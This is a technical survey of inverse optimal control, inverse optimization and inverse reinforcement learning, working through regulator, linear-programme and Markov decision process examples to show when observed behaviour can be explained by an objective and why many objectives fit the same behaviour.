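# Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning: shared problems and what the older work anticipated

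## The inverse problem as three fields pose it

Inverse optimal control is the problem of working out, from a system's behaviour, which objective that behaviour optimizes. Engineers normally solve the forward problem, in which they choose an objective, such as keeping error or fuel use small, describe how the system responds to commands, and compute the best commands. In the inverse problem, someone already has the commands, or has observed them, and wants the objective. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan shipments, schedules and networks, call their version inverse optimization, and machine learning researchers call theirs inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

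A driver who always takes the coast road instead of the motorway may be avoiding the motorway's toll, or he may like the sea. Watching him longer on the same two roads will not distinguish these explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what he will do if the toll is removed. A driver who does not care how he travels could also take the coast road every time. Several objectives can therefore explain the same behaviour, and a few can explain any behaviour, so the choice of objective affects predictions about new conditions. Researchers in all three fields encountered this problem.

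The inverse problem has the same general form in all three fields, and *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) gives a notation for it. A forward problem is to find the x that minimises a function f(x, θ) over the allowed choices, where θ stands for the parameters of the objective. Given an observed choice x̂, the inverse-feasible set contains every θ for which x̂ is a minimiser. Solving the inverse problem means describing that set or picking a member of it by some further rule. The fields differ in the condition that identifies a minimiser, so the forward problems have to come first.

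### Control theory: the linear-quadratic regulator

The state x is a list of n numbers, say the position and speed of a vehicle, and the control u is a list of m numbers that an operator or a computer can set. The system to be controlled, which engineers call the plant, moves according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

and the regulator's task is to bring x to zero while keeping down the cost

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, from time zero onwards without end.

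The matrix Q sets the charge for being away from zero and R the charge for effort. Q may leave some deviations free but must not reward any, and R must make every nonzero control cost something. Under mild conditions on the plant the best control is then a fixed linear feedback, u = −Kx, where K is the feedback gain. Engineers find it by solving the algebraic Riccati equation for a symmetric matrix P,

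AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0,

and setting K = R⁻¹BᵀP. P has a meaning of its own: xᵀPx is the total cost of starting at x and behaving optimally from then on. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, treat the version with a fixed end time, in which P and K change as the clock runs and a differential equation takes the place of the algebraic one.

In the inverse problem, A, B and K are known and Q and R are unknown. Q and R are a solution if some P satisfies both equations. Their scale is ambiguous, because multiplying Q and R by five also multiplies P by five and leaves K unchanged. Cao and colleagues point out that most studies remove this ambiguity by fixing R as the identity matrix, a convention known as a normalization.

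With one state and one control the whole inverse fits in a few lines. Let the plant be dx/dt = −ax + u, so that without any control x dies away at rate a, and let R = 1. Then A = −a and B = 1, the gain K equals P, and the Riccati equation reads −2aP − P² + Q = 0. Put K in the place of P and solve for the state weight:

Q = K² + 2aK = K(K + 2a).

An observer who sees the gain K = 2 on a plant with a = 1, and sets R = 1, concludes that Q = 8. This can be checked without the Riccati equation. Starting from x = 1, a controller with gain K gives x = e^(−(1+K)t), and the total cost is (8 + K²) / (2(1 + K)). The cost is 2.25 for K = 1, 2 for K = 2, and 2.125 for K = 3, and the minimum is at K = 2. If the observer had chosen R = 5, the answer would have been Q = 40, so the behaviour determines only the ratio Q/R.

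In the scalar case, the gain determines the state weight once the weights are normalized. With two states and one control, K has two entries and a symmetric Q has three, so the gain no longer determines the state weights, even after the normalization.

### Operations research: the linear programme

In a linear programme, a planner chooses quantities x₁, x₂ and so on to minimise a total cost Σ cⱼxⱼ. The plan must meet linear requirements Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ bᵢ, and each quantity has a lower and an upper limit. The planner chooses a single plan, and the problem involves no time or feedback.

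A plan is optimal exactly when one can assign every requirement a price πᵢ, zero or more, so that the following conditions hold. The price is zero for any requirement that the plan more than meets. For a quantity strictly between its limits, the unit cost equals the total value, at these prices, of what one unit contributes to the requirements. The unit cost may be higher than that value for a quantity at its lower limit, and lower for a quantity at its upper limit. Textbooks call the prices dual variables and the conditions complementary slackness.

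Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, keep these conditions but fix the plan x⁰ and solve for the costs as well as the prices. They call a cost vector "inverse feasible" if it makes x⁰ optimal. Because every condition is linear in costs and prices, the inverse-feasible vectors form a region with flat sides.

For example, suppose a firm must ship at least ten units over two routes and sends all ten by route 1. The flow on route 1 is strictly between its limits, so its cost d₁ equals the price π of the requirement. Route 2 carries nothing, so its cost d₂ may be π or anything higher. The inverse-feasible region is therefore all pairs (d₁, d₂) with 0 ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂. The observer learns that route 1 costs no more per unit than route 2, but not how large the difference is.

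Ahuja and Orlin then add an estimate c of the costs, perhaps a poor one, which the regulator problem lacked, and look for the inverse-feasible vector nearest to it. If the estimate is 5 for route 1 and 3 for route 2, the observed plan looks like a mistake. Changing both costs to 4 makes the plan optimal, and no other way of making it optimal has a smaller maximum change. They prove that the inverse of a linear programme is also a linear programme, whether distance is measured by the largest change or by the weighted sum of the changes, so the inverse is no harder in kind to compute than the original.

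### Machine learning: the Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, and its usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, list its parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward r(s, a). A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. A policy assigns actions to states, and the agent wants the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. The value V*(s) of a state is that sum under the best policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

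V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′) ].

A policy is optimal when the action it picks in every state attains this maximum. The Bellman equation plays the same role here as the Riccati equation does for the regulator, and it becomes the Riccati equation when written in continuous time for a linear plant and a quadratic cost.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the behaviour is given instead of the reward, and the problem is to find which rewards make the observed action optimal in every state. Suppose an agent moves between a hall and a kitchen and can, in either room, stay or cross over. It crosses from the hall to the kitchen and then stays there. If the reward depends only on the room, the conditions for both rooms reduce to r(kitchen) ≥ r(hall). The solutions again form a region bounded by an inequality, and they include the reward that is zero everywhere.

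### Who wanted the answer, and for what

Of the three fields, control theory posed the inverse problem first. In a 1963 RAND Corporation memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman completely solved a narrower version of the problem. He asked for all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal, assuming a linear plant with constant coefficients, a constant linear law, measurable states, a quadratic cost and a single control variable. His main result is a test on the system's frequency response, which a stable law passes exactly when it is optimal for some cost of this kind.

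*On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a 1965 report for NASA by Obermayer and Muckler, describes how designers of the time tried one performance index after another until they liked the response. The real criterion was therefore their own judgment, and the computed optimum was optimal only for an index they had picked by taste. Kalman, whom the report quotes, still saw a scientific use for the inverse problem, since one might "discover general properties shared by all optimal control laws". He was interested in the properties of controllers rather than in anyone's wishes.

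Obermayer and Muckler soon applied the inverse method to human operators. They assumed that a person steering a machine tries to optimise something, and they used published models of human tracking to compute what that might be. They called their data inconclusive but reported some trends that fitted the hypothesis.

Operations research came to its inverse problem through geophysics. Ahuja and Orlin credit geophysicists with the first studies of inverse problems, and trace mathematical programmers' interest to Burton and Toint's 1992 and 1994 papers on earthquake waves. The analyst divides a region into cells, assumes that a seismic wave takes the quickest path through them, and reconstructs each cell's travel time from the arrival times at observation stations. No one chooses the path, and the unknown costs are physical quantities, with a prior estimate based on what geologists know about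 the ground.

Another of their applications uses the inverse problem to set an objective rather than infer one. A transport planner knows which traffic flow would be best for the whole network and wants drivers, each minimising their own cost, to produce it. Solving the inverse problem gives the tolls that make them do so while keeping either the total toll or the highest toll as small as possible.

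Ahuja and Orlin circulated a first version of *Inverse Optimization* as a working paper, *Inverse Optimization, Part 1*, in February 1998, and *Operations Research* published the article in 2001. Some later work, such as *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025), dates the whole field from the 2001 article. By its own account, the article gives a unified treatment of a subject that others had begun studying almost a decade earlier.

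In machine learning, the problem dates from July 1998, the same year as the working paper. Russell's three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a problem but offered no algorithm. According to Adams and colleagues, Russell wanted to determine the reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time in varied circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches it, and a model of its environment. Arora and Doshi (2021) add in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* that the motive was to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, for which nobody can simply write the reward down.

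Andrew Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which names two uses. One is to find the reward that a natural system is optimising. The other is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill by watching an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that their algorithm produces a policy that scores nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. The ambiguity of the inverse problem is therefore mostly harmless when the aim is to copy a skill in the same surroundings, but it is the main obstacle to learning what the agent wants.

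Another aim, between these, is to carry behaviour over to new conditions. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make the old policy useless while the reward still applies. In the scalar regulator, if the plant changes from a = 1 to a = 0, someone who copied the gain keeps K = 2, while someone who inferred Q = 8 recomputes and gets K = √8, about 2.83. Recomputing helps only if Q = 8 was the right inference.

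The use of the two names has since changed. Adams and colleagues describe inverse optimal control as essentially the continuous version of IRL, and regard the terms as interchangeable in the literature from about 2012. They also describe an earlier line of control work that started from a function guaranteeing stability and used no demonstrations. Arora and Doshi write that inverse optimal control learns a mapping from states to actions and need not recover any reward. That does not fit Kalman's problem, in which the mapping is given and the cost has to be found.

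### What changes from one setting to another

The founding problems differ in more than vocabulary, as the following comparison of their basic forms shows.

| | Control theory | Operations research | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer has | The whole control law, u = −Kx | One decision | The whole policy, or a finite set of trajectories |
| States | Continuous | None; a vector of quantities | Finite, with extensions to infinite |
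| Dynamics | Known linear plant | None; known constraints instead | Usually known transition probabilities |
| Optimality | Exact | Exact, later also approximate | Exact at first, later noisy |
| Form of the objective | Quadratic in state and control | Linear in the quantities | One number per state or per state and action, or a weighted sum of features |

Knowing K means knowing what the controller would do in every state, including states it never reaches. A set of trajectories covers only the states the agent visited, and each unvisited state removes some conditions on the reward, so the set of rewards that fit can only grow. Linear structure makes up for much of this, because an observer who assumes u = −Kx can determine K from just n recorded pairs of state and control, provided the n states are linearly independent. In a finite MDP, the action in one state puts no such constraint on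 the action in another.

The inverse problem yields an equation when the choices are continuous and an inequality when they are finite. The regulator can adjust its control by any small amount, so its best gain changes with any small change in the weights. Raising Q from 8 to 9, for example, moves the best gain from 2 to about 2.16. This is why the observed gain was enough to recover a single number. The agent in the hall can only cross or stay, and it crosses whether the kitchen is slightly better or a hundred times better. Finite choices therefore show which option the agent prefers but not how strongly. The linear programme is an exception because its quantities are continuous but it behaves like the MDP. Its optimum sits at a corner of the feasible region and stays there under small changes in cost.

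An error in the assumed dynamics causes an error in the inferred objective. An observer who sees K = 2 and wrongly believes that a = 0 will infer Q = 4, while one who believes that a = 3 will infer Q = 16. If the observer records only the state and sees it decay at rate 3, then K + a = 3, and each value of a from 0 up to 3 gives a different answer, Q = 9 − a². *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) treats a hard case in which the plant, the expert's cost matrices and the expert's gain are all unknown, but it accepts any Q that reproduces the expert's gain once the researcher has chosen R. In operations research the constraints correspond to the dynamics, and Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, define the field to include inferring the constraints.

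Assuming exact optimality can make the inferred costs sensitive to small errors in the observed decision. If the firm with two routes sends nine units by route 1 and, through a clerk's error, one by route 2, both quantities lie strictly between their limits, so both costs must equal π. The conclusion changes from "route 1 costs no more than route 2" to "the routes cost the same", and the set of possible cost vectors shrinks from a region to a line. Chan and colleagues therefore allow objectives that make a decision only approximately optimal.

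Machine learning researchers often also model the noise, with an agent that usually takes better actions and sometimes worse ones. The agent's mistakes can then be informative, since an agent that picks the better option 99 times in 100 presumably sees a larger gap between the options than one that picks it 60 times. Exactly optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, even when the observer knows that behaviour perfectly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from this fact and characterises all the rewards that lead to a given policy when the agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness (entropy regularization).

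Finally, the form of the objective determines how much behavior the analyst can explain. Kalman's costs penalize state and control separately. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) allowed a cross term, a product of state and control, and showed that every linear feedback then becomes optimal for some quadratic cost. In the scalar case, for example, the cost ∫ (u + Kx)² dt is never negative, and the law u = −Kx makes it zero for any K. A reward table in an MDP is nearly as permissive, with a free number for each state or state-action pair. Writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, as Arora and Doshi describe, leaves only the weights unknown, but assumes that the agent cares about those features and no others.

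## Whether any objective can explain the behaviour

An observer needs to know whether any objective of the assumed kind fits an agent's behaviour before asking which one the agent has. The claim that the agent is optimising can be refuted only if some behaviours fit no such objective. Otherwise the claim has no content, and the inferred objective may be little more than a copy of the recorded behaviour. In the 1960s, control theorists found a way to test whether behaviour fits any cost in one particular family.

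### A test that a control law can fail

Kalman worked with a single control u, which lets us write the cost as ∫ (xᵀQx + u²) dt, and a linear law u = −Kx. His test rests on a quantity called the return difference. Imagine cutting the feedback loop where the command enters the plant, and feeding in a sine wave of frequency ω at the cut. The plant responds, the controller reads the state, and a wave of the same frequency comes back on the other side of the cut. The return difference is the wave that went in minus the wave that came back, as a multiple of the wave that went in:

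1 + K(jωI − A)⁻¹B,

where j is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix. It is a complex number, so it has a magnitude. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some cost of this form if and only if that magnitude is at least one at every frequency.

Half of the proof is short. The Riccati equation, together with K = BᵀP, gives

|1 + K(jωI − A)⁻¹B|² = 1 + z\*Qz, with z = (jωI − A)⁻¹B,

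where z\* is the conjugate transpose of z. Q may not reward any deviation, so z\*Qz is never negative and an optimal law must pass. The harder half is the converse, that a law which passes always has a suitable Q.

The plant dx/dt = x + u is unstable without control, and the feedback u = −Kx stabilises it when the gain K exceeds 1. The squared magnitude of the return difference is (ω² + (K − 1)²) / (ω² + 1), which for a stabilising gain is at least one at every frequency only when K is 2 or more. A gain of 3 meets this condition, and the scalar formula of the previous section, with a = −1, gives Q = K(K − 2) = 3. A gain of 1.5 stabilises the plant but fails the condition. Its return difference has magnitude 0.5 at zero frequency, and the formula gives Q = −0.75, a cost that rewards the controller for keeping x away from zero.

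Starting from x = 1, a controller with gain K has total squared effort K²/(2(K − 1)) and total squared deviation 1/(2(K − 1)). A gain of 2 gives an effort of 2 and a deviation of 0.5. A gain of 1.5 gives an effort of 2.25 and a deviation of 1. Both are higher because the weaker controller takes longer to overcome the plant's own growth, so no cost function that penalises effort and deviation can favour it.

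The return difference can also be interpreted without reference to an objective. In *The Parameter Variation Problem in State Feedback Control Systems*, Perkins and Cruz (1963) compared a feedback controller with one that issues the same commands from a schedule fixed in advance. If the real plant differs a little from its model, both controllers make errors, and at each frequency the feedback controller's error is the scheduled controller's error divided by a return difference. On the stable plant dx/dt = −x + u with K = 2, the return difference at zero frequency is 3, so feedback cuts a constant error to a third. Perkins and Cruz proved that, for a plant with one control, a feedback design that has smaller errors than the schedule in this sense is optimal for some quadratic cost. Their result is closely related to Kalman's but not identical, because they cut the loop at the plant's output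 and Kalman cut it at the input.

A hand-tuned controller can therefore pass Kalman's test because it is robust, even if its designer never considered a cost function. Passing means that some cost function would explain the control law, but it is not evidence that anyone or anything was minimising one.

Yokoyama's doctoral thesis, *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (1969), set out to separate control laws that are optimal in some sense from those that are not. It largely rules out explaining the gain of 1.5 with a more elaborate penalty on the state. Yokoyama let that penalty be any polynomial and kept the penalty on control quadratic. He showed that, for a controllable linear plant under a linear law, a total penalty that is never negative must still be quadratic. In the example, that leads back to Q = −0.75.

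### Several controls, and negative weights

With several controls, the observer must find R as well as Q. Jameson and Kreindler gave conditions for this case in 1973. The square matrix KB must have as many independent real eigenvectors as there are controls, the same rank as K, and no negative eigenvalues. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) restates these conditions for a problem with a fixed end time. There R is the identity, and KB must be symmetric, which is stricter than the eigenvector condition.

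The conditions follow from the formula for the optimal gain, K = R⁻¹BᵀP. Under this formula, KB is R⁻¹ times BᵀPB, a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and such a product always has real eigenvalues and eigenvectors. If two controls each move one coordinate directly, so that B is the identity, the law u₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = −x₁ − 2x₂ brings both coordinates to zero along a spiral. But the eigenvalues of KB are 2 ± j, so the law fails this condition. An optimal controller in this setting pushes downhill on the cost-to-go xᵀPx, which cannot keep falling all the way round a circle.

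The rank and sign conditions can rule out a control law even when there is only one control. Let the state be a vehicle's position and speed, and let the control be its acceleration, so that u = −k₁(position) − k₂(speed) and KB is just k₂. A law that reacts to position but ignores speed has k₂ = 0 and fails the rank condition. It acts like a spring with no damper. Any positive k₂ satisfies all three conditions, but Kalman's test is stricter and requires k₂² ≥ 2k₁. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the three conditions hold, Kalman's test fails, and the cost that fits has a weight of −1 on squared speed. The three conditions ensure that a suitable P exists, but the Riccati equation then determines Q, which can have negative entries.

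Researchers have found negative weights in fits to human data, so whether an observer should accept them is a practical question. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) allows them, and so must first establish when the forward problem has a solution. For example, on the runaway plant with Q = −0.75 and R = 1, a controller could use a gain of 0.5, let x grow, and lower the objective by 0.5x² per unit of time indefinitely, so no best control exists. If the problem also requires x to return to zero, the best control is a gain of 1.5. The negative weight therefore explains the behaviour only together with an assumption about where the agent must end up.

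### Objectives that copy the behaviour

*Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) removed this test by allowing a cross term between state and control in the cost. For the law that failed, u = −1.5x, the matching cost is (u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x². This cost penalises any departure from the observed law, so it explains the gain of 1.5 only by assuming it. The paper also lets the cost include derivatives of the control, which makes every sufficiently smooth linear controller optimal, including controllers with internal memory and controllers that also respond to outside signals.

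In *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) start from a well-tuned linear controller and add limits on the state and control without changing its behaviour when no limit binds. Model predictive control, which re-solves an optimization at every step, can enforce the limits but needs a cost. They proved that every linear law that stabilises the plant has a matching cost that is positive for every nonzero combination of state and control, provided the cost may include a term in the product of the two. An earlier method that left out this term could match some controllers only approximately. The cost is chosen to reproduce the law, with no claim that it is the controller's true objective, and it also determines what happens when a limit binds.

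Their theorem covers only stabilising laws, and one of their examples shows what can go wrong with other laws. For the plant x₊ = 0.9x + 0.1u, where x₊ is the next state, the law u = 2x makes x grow by 10% at each step. The cost (u − 2x)² is zero under this law. But if the problem requires x to return to zero, the best law for the same cost is u = 0.0909x, which differs from the original.

Product terms are sometimes justified. The gain of 1.5 on dx/dt = x + u is also optimal for the cost (u + x)² + 0.25x². Since u + x is the rate of change of x, this cost penalises speed and distance from zero, which might suit a passenger who dislikes sudden movement. Expanding it gives the product 2xu, which Kalman's family excludes. The gain can therefore be explained as a way of moving smoothly, though not as a way of saving effort. Leaving out the cross term is a substantive assumption about what the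 agent may care about, and it would be wrong for this passenger.

In a finite Markov decision process, it is even easier to construct a reward that explains the observed behaviour. The reward is 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the observed policy gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and any departure gives less. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward in every environment, and that a deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one. For example, an agent that paces between the hall and the kitchen forever is optimal for a reward that gives 1 for each crossing.

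Noisy agents fare no differently. If λ is the weight on the agent's bonus for randomness, Cao and colleagues show that any policy π giving every action some probability is optimal for the reward

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′),

whatever function v one chooses. With v = 0 the reward is the logarithm of the observed probability, another copy of the behaviour. They also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk free numbers and the policy pins down only n(k − 1), so a solution always exists and n numbers remain free. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about agents whose choices follow a softmax rule, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Such a model rules out only policies that give some action a probability of exactly zero, and no finite record can establish that.

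If the agent is exactly optimal, a reward can explain random behaviour only to a limited extent. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that each reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and that every policy choosing only from those sets, with any probabilities, is optimal. A reward can therefore make it optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but only if playing rock every time is also optimal. Similarly, a reward that makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal must also make it optimal to choose sometimes left and sometimes right.

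### Restrictions that bring a test back

The copying objectives depend on a penalty or reward tied to the action in each state. Without one, some behaviour again becomes impossible to explain. Suppose the reward in the hall and kitchen depends only on the room, and the agent is noisy in the way Cao and colleagues assume. Both rooms offer the same two destinations, and only the comparison between them affects the choice, so the agent must be equally likely to choose the kitchen from either room. If it crosses from the hall 90% of the time, it must also stay in the kitchen 90% of the time. No such reward can explain an agent that stays put 90% of the time in both rooms. A penalty for crossing could explain it, so the observation rules out only optimisation of a reward that depends on the room alone. Cao and colleagues give the general condition under which a reward that does not depend on the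 action can explain a policy.

Another restriction is to require one objective to serve in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues show that when two agents share a reward but face sufficiently different transitions or discount rates, the common reward is either unique up to a constant or does not exist. The regulator shows how the test would run. A controller with gain 3 on dx/dt = x + u fits three of the costs already met:

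| Cost that fits gain 3 on dx/dt = x + u | Gain it predicts on dx/dt = u |
|---|---|
| 3x² + u² (deviation and effort) | 1.73 |
| (dx/dt)² + 4x² (deviation and speed) | 2 |
| (u + 3x)² (copy of the law) | 3 |

Moving the controller to the second plant distinguishes them. The copy predicts that the agent will keep its habit whatever the plant does. A gain of 2.5 on the second plant would refute all three.

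Time can serve as the second environment. An agent with a fixed deadline changes its policy as the deadline approaches, and the observer can require one reward to account for all the stages. Cao and colleagues note that an arbitrary policy may not fit any such reward, but that any policy can be explained if the reward can change from stage to stage.

All of these tests assume a fixed behavioural model, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes as a function that takes a reward and returns the policy that an agent with that reward would follow. Exact optimality is one such model, and the softmax rule is another. A model can explain a behaviour if it outputs that behaviour for some reward, so "this agent is optimising" is testable only relative to a model chosen beforehand.

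### When the planner is unknown too

People plan badly in systematic ways, so an observer may not know the behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let that model vary. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which can be any function from rewards to policies. A pair (R, p) is compatible with the person if p(R) equals the person's policy, which they assume the observer knows completely.

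Every reward is then compatible with the observed policy, because for any R one can choose a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy. A driver who takes the coast road may love the sea and plan well, or hate the sea and plan as badly as possible. More observation does not help, since the observer can already predict everything the driver will do. A machine that acts on the inferred reward could therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy the machine adopts, some reward makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible.

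The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they list three degenerate pairs. The first combines a reward that is zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. The second combines a reward of 1 for the observed action, the same copying reward as in the finite MDP, with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. The third negates both parts of the second, so the observed action has a reward of −1 and the planner chooses the action with the smallest immediate reward.

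Running the planner of the simplest compatible pair on its reward yields the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair. Negating both the planner and the reward of the pair one would like to find gives a pair that fits equally well and is nearly the same length, but its reward is the opposite of what the person wants. These results assume a programming language in which the extra instructions are short, since a language built for the purpose could make any pair short.

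Armstrong and Mindermann label the remaining step, that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, a conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair must specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also say that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and within one person from day to day, and that long efforts to find a simple recipe have failed.

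Critics of this step reply that the sensible pair may be long without being longer than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might work by running a planner on a reward. The degenerate pairs, which include a copy of the policy, would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it. Defenders answer that the sensible pair also specifies how far a person falls short of their own interests in each situation, which the degenerate pairs set to a constant. But if the sensible pair is the shortest way to produce the policy, that information adds no length. The objection seems sound to that extent, but it leaves the conjecture open, because a brain that evolution assembled piecemeal may have no short description that divides neatly into what it wants and how it plans.

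A second reply is that the argument proves too much. One can also divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in silly ways, for instance into an empty beginning and a law that lists every event, yet physicists rely on simplicity successfully. The usual answer is that physicists use simplicity for prediction, and it would work just as well for predicting the driver. The difficulty arises when we try to divide a fully known policy further into planner and reward. Critics of the argument can fairly respond that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need the right division between laws and initial conditions.

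The negated pair is a less serious problem than it looks. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand, and hypotheses of "nearly the same length" need not have nearly the same weight. Which member of the pair is shorter, however, depends on whether the language has maximising or minimising as its basic operation. Control theorists minimise costs and machine learning researchers maximise rewards, and each could describe the other's agent by flipping two signs. The data cannot settle whether the agent seeks or avoids the second item in the pair, but one bit of outside information can. Ruling out the other degenerate pairs takes little more information, though defenders of the argument expect almost equally bad pairs to replace them.

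When someone remarks that he would be out running if he had more willpower, the remark is itself behaviour, and the planner that always outputs the observed policy outputs the remark too. The remark can't rule out the empty reward or reveal anything about his planner unless the observer assumes that people usually report their wishes honestly and with some insight. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative, and they argue that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

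## Different objectives with the same optimal behaviour

If an observer assumes that an agent plans without error and finds a cost that explains its behaviour, many other costs will explain it equally well, and they need not be multiples of the first. Bellman and Kalaba allowed for more than one answer in 1963. Control theorists had described most of this ambiguity for linear regulators by the mid-1970s, and machine learning researchers described nearly the same ambiguity for Markov decision processes in 1999.

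### Costs that differ by a rate of change

Three costs from the previous section fit a gain of 3 on the plant dx/dt = x + u. Multiplied out, the second and third turn out to contain the first:

3x² + u²

(dx/dt)² + 4x² = 3x² + u² + (2x² + 2xu)

(u + 3x)² = 3x² + u² + 3(2x² + 2xu)

Since dx/dt = x + u, the expression 2x² + 2xu is the rate at which x² changes, and its integral over time is the final value of x² minus the initial value. If x starts at 1 and ends at 0, the extra term adds −1 to the second cost and −3 to the third, whatever control takes it there. The minimum costs are 3, 2 and 0, but the same control achieves all three.

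For any plant and any smooth function φ of the state, adding dφ/dt to the running cost changes the total cost by φ(final state) − φ(initial state). The initial state is fixed. If the controller must bring the state to zero, the final state is also the same for every control, so all totals shift by the same amount and the optimal control does not change. If the problem stops at a fixed time with the final state left free, φ(final state) depends on the control, and one has to subtract φ from the terminal cost to compensate.

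Every quadratic cost that explains a law u = −Kx contains such a term. When P solves the Riccati equation,

xᵀQx + uᵀRu = (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) − d(xᵀPx)/dt,

as one can check by multiplying out. The first term on the right charges the controller for departing from the observed law, and is the copying objective of the previous section. The second term is a rate of change, which has no effect on what is best. The cost 3x² + u², which looks like a statement about deviation and effort, is therefore the copy (u + 3x)² with three times the rate of change of x² taken away. The same identity accounts for the odd cost u² − 0.75x², which explained the gain of 1.5 only if x had to return to zero. It equals (u + 1.5x)² minus 1.5 times the rate of change of x², a term that has no effect only when the final state is fixed.

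### A weight that does not affect the control

The vehicle of the previous section, with position x₁, speed x₂ and acceleration u, is the standard small example. Engineers call it the double integrator, because integrating the control once gives the speed and integrating it again gives the position. Let R = 1, and let Q have diagonal entries q₁₁ and q₂₂ and the cross weight q₁₂, so that the running cost is

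q₁₁x₁² + 2q₁₂x₁x₂ + q₂₂x₂² + u².

The gain is K = [p₁₂, p₂₂], the second row of P, and the Riccati equation reduces to three lines:

p₁₂² = q₁₁

p₂₂² = q₂₂ + 2p₁₂

p₁₁ = p₁₂p₂₂ − q₁₂

If Q is the identity, then p₁₂ = 1 and p₂₂ = √3, so the gain is about [1, 1.73]. The cross weight q₁₂ appears only in the last line, which determines p₁₁, and p₁₁ is not part of the gain. Changing q₁₂ to any value from −1 to 1 therefore gives the same control. Beyond those limits, Q would reward some deviations, which the standard regulator does not allow.

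This is because the speed x₂ is the rate of change of the position x₁, so 2x₁x₂ is the rate of change of x₁². The integral of 2x₁x₂ is therefore exactly −1 for any vehicle that starts at rest at x₁ = 1 and ends at rest at zero. The lowest total cost, p₁₁ = 1.73 − q₁₂, falls from 2.73 to 0.73 as q₁₂ rises from −1 to 1, but the vehicle's optimal motion stays the same.

At the two limits, the state penalty becomes (x₁ − x₂)² or (x₁ + x₂)². The penalty (x₁ + x₂)² is zero when the vehicle heads home at a speed equal to its distance from home, and (x₁ − x₂)² is zero when it moves away from home at that speed. An observer who inferred drivers' wishes from these penalties would conclude that two drivers who behave identically want opposite things.

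Kalman's return-difference identity, given in the previous section, leads to the same result. The weights enter it only through z\*Qz, where z is the state's response to a sine wave in the control. In that response, position and speed are a quarter of a cycle out of phase, so their product averages to zero over each cycle and q₁₂ drops out of z\*Qz at every frequency.

### How many weights a gain can determine

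With n states and one control, a symmetric Q has n(n + 1)/2 entries and the gain has n. Even after the observer sets R = 1, the gain leaves n(n − 1)/2 numbers undetermined. That is one for the double integrator, 3 for a system with three states and 45 for one with ten.

Rates of change account for all of them. The rate of change of xᵀMx, for a symmetric matrix M, is

xᵀ(AᵀM + MA)x + 2xᵀMBu.

The last term is a product of state and control, which the standard cost excludes, so the cost keeps its standard form only if MB = 0. With one control, this imposes n conditions on the n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries of M and leaves n(n − 1)/2 free parameters. With m independent controls, it leaves (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2. When there are as many independent controls as states, M must be zero and this ambiguity disappears, provided R is fixed.

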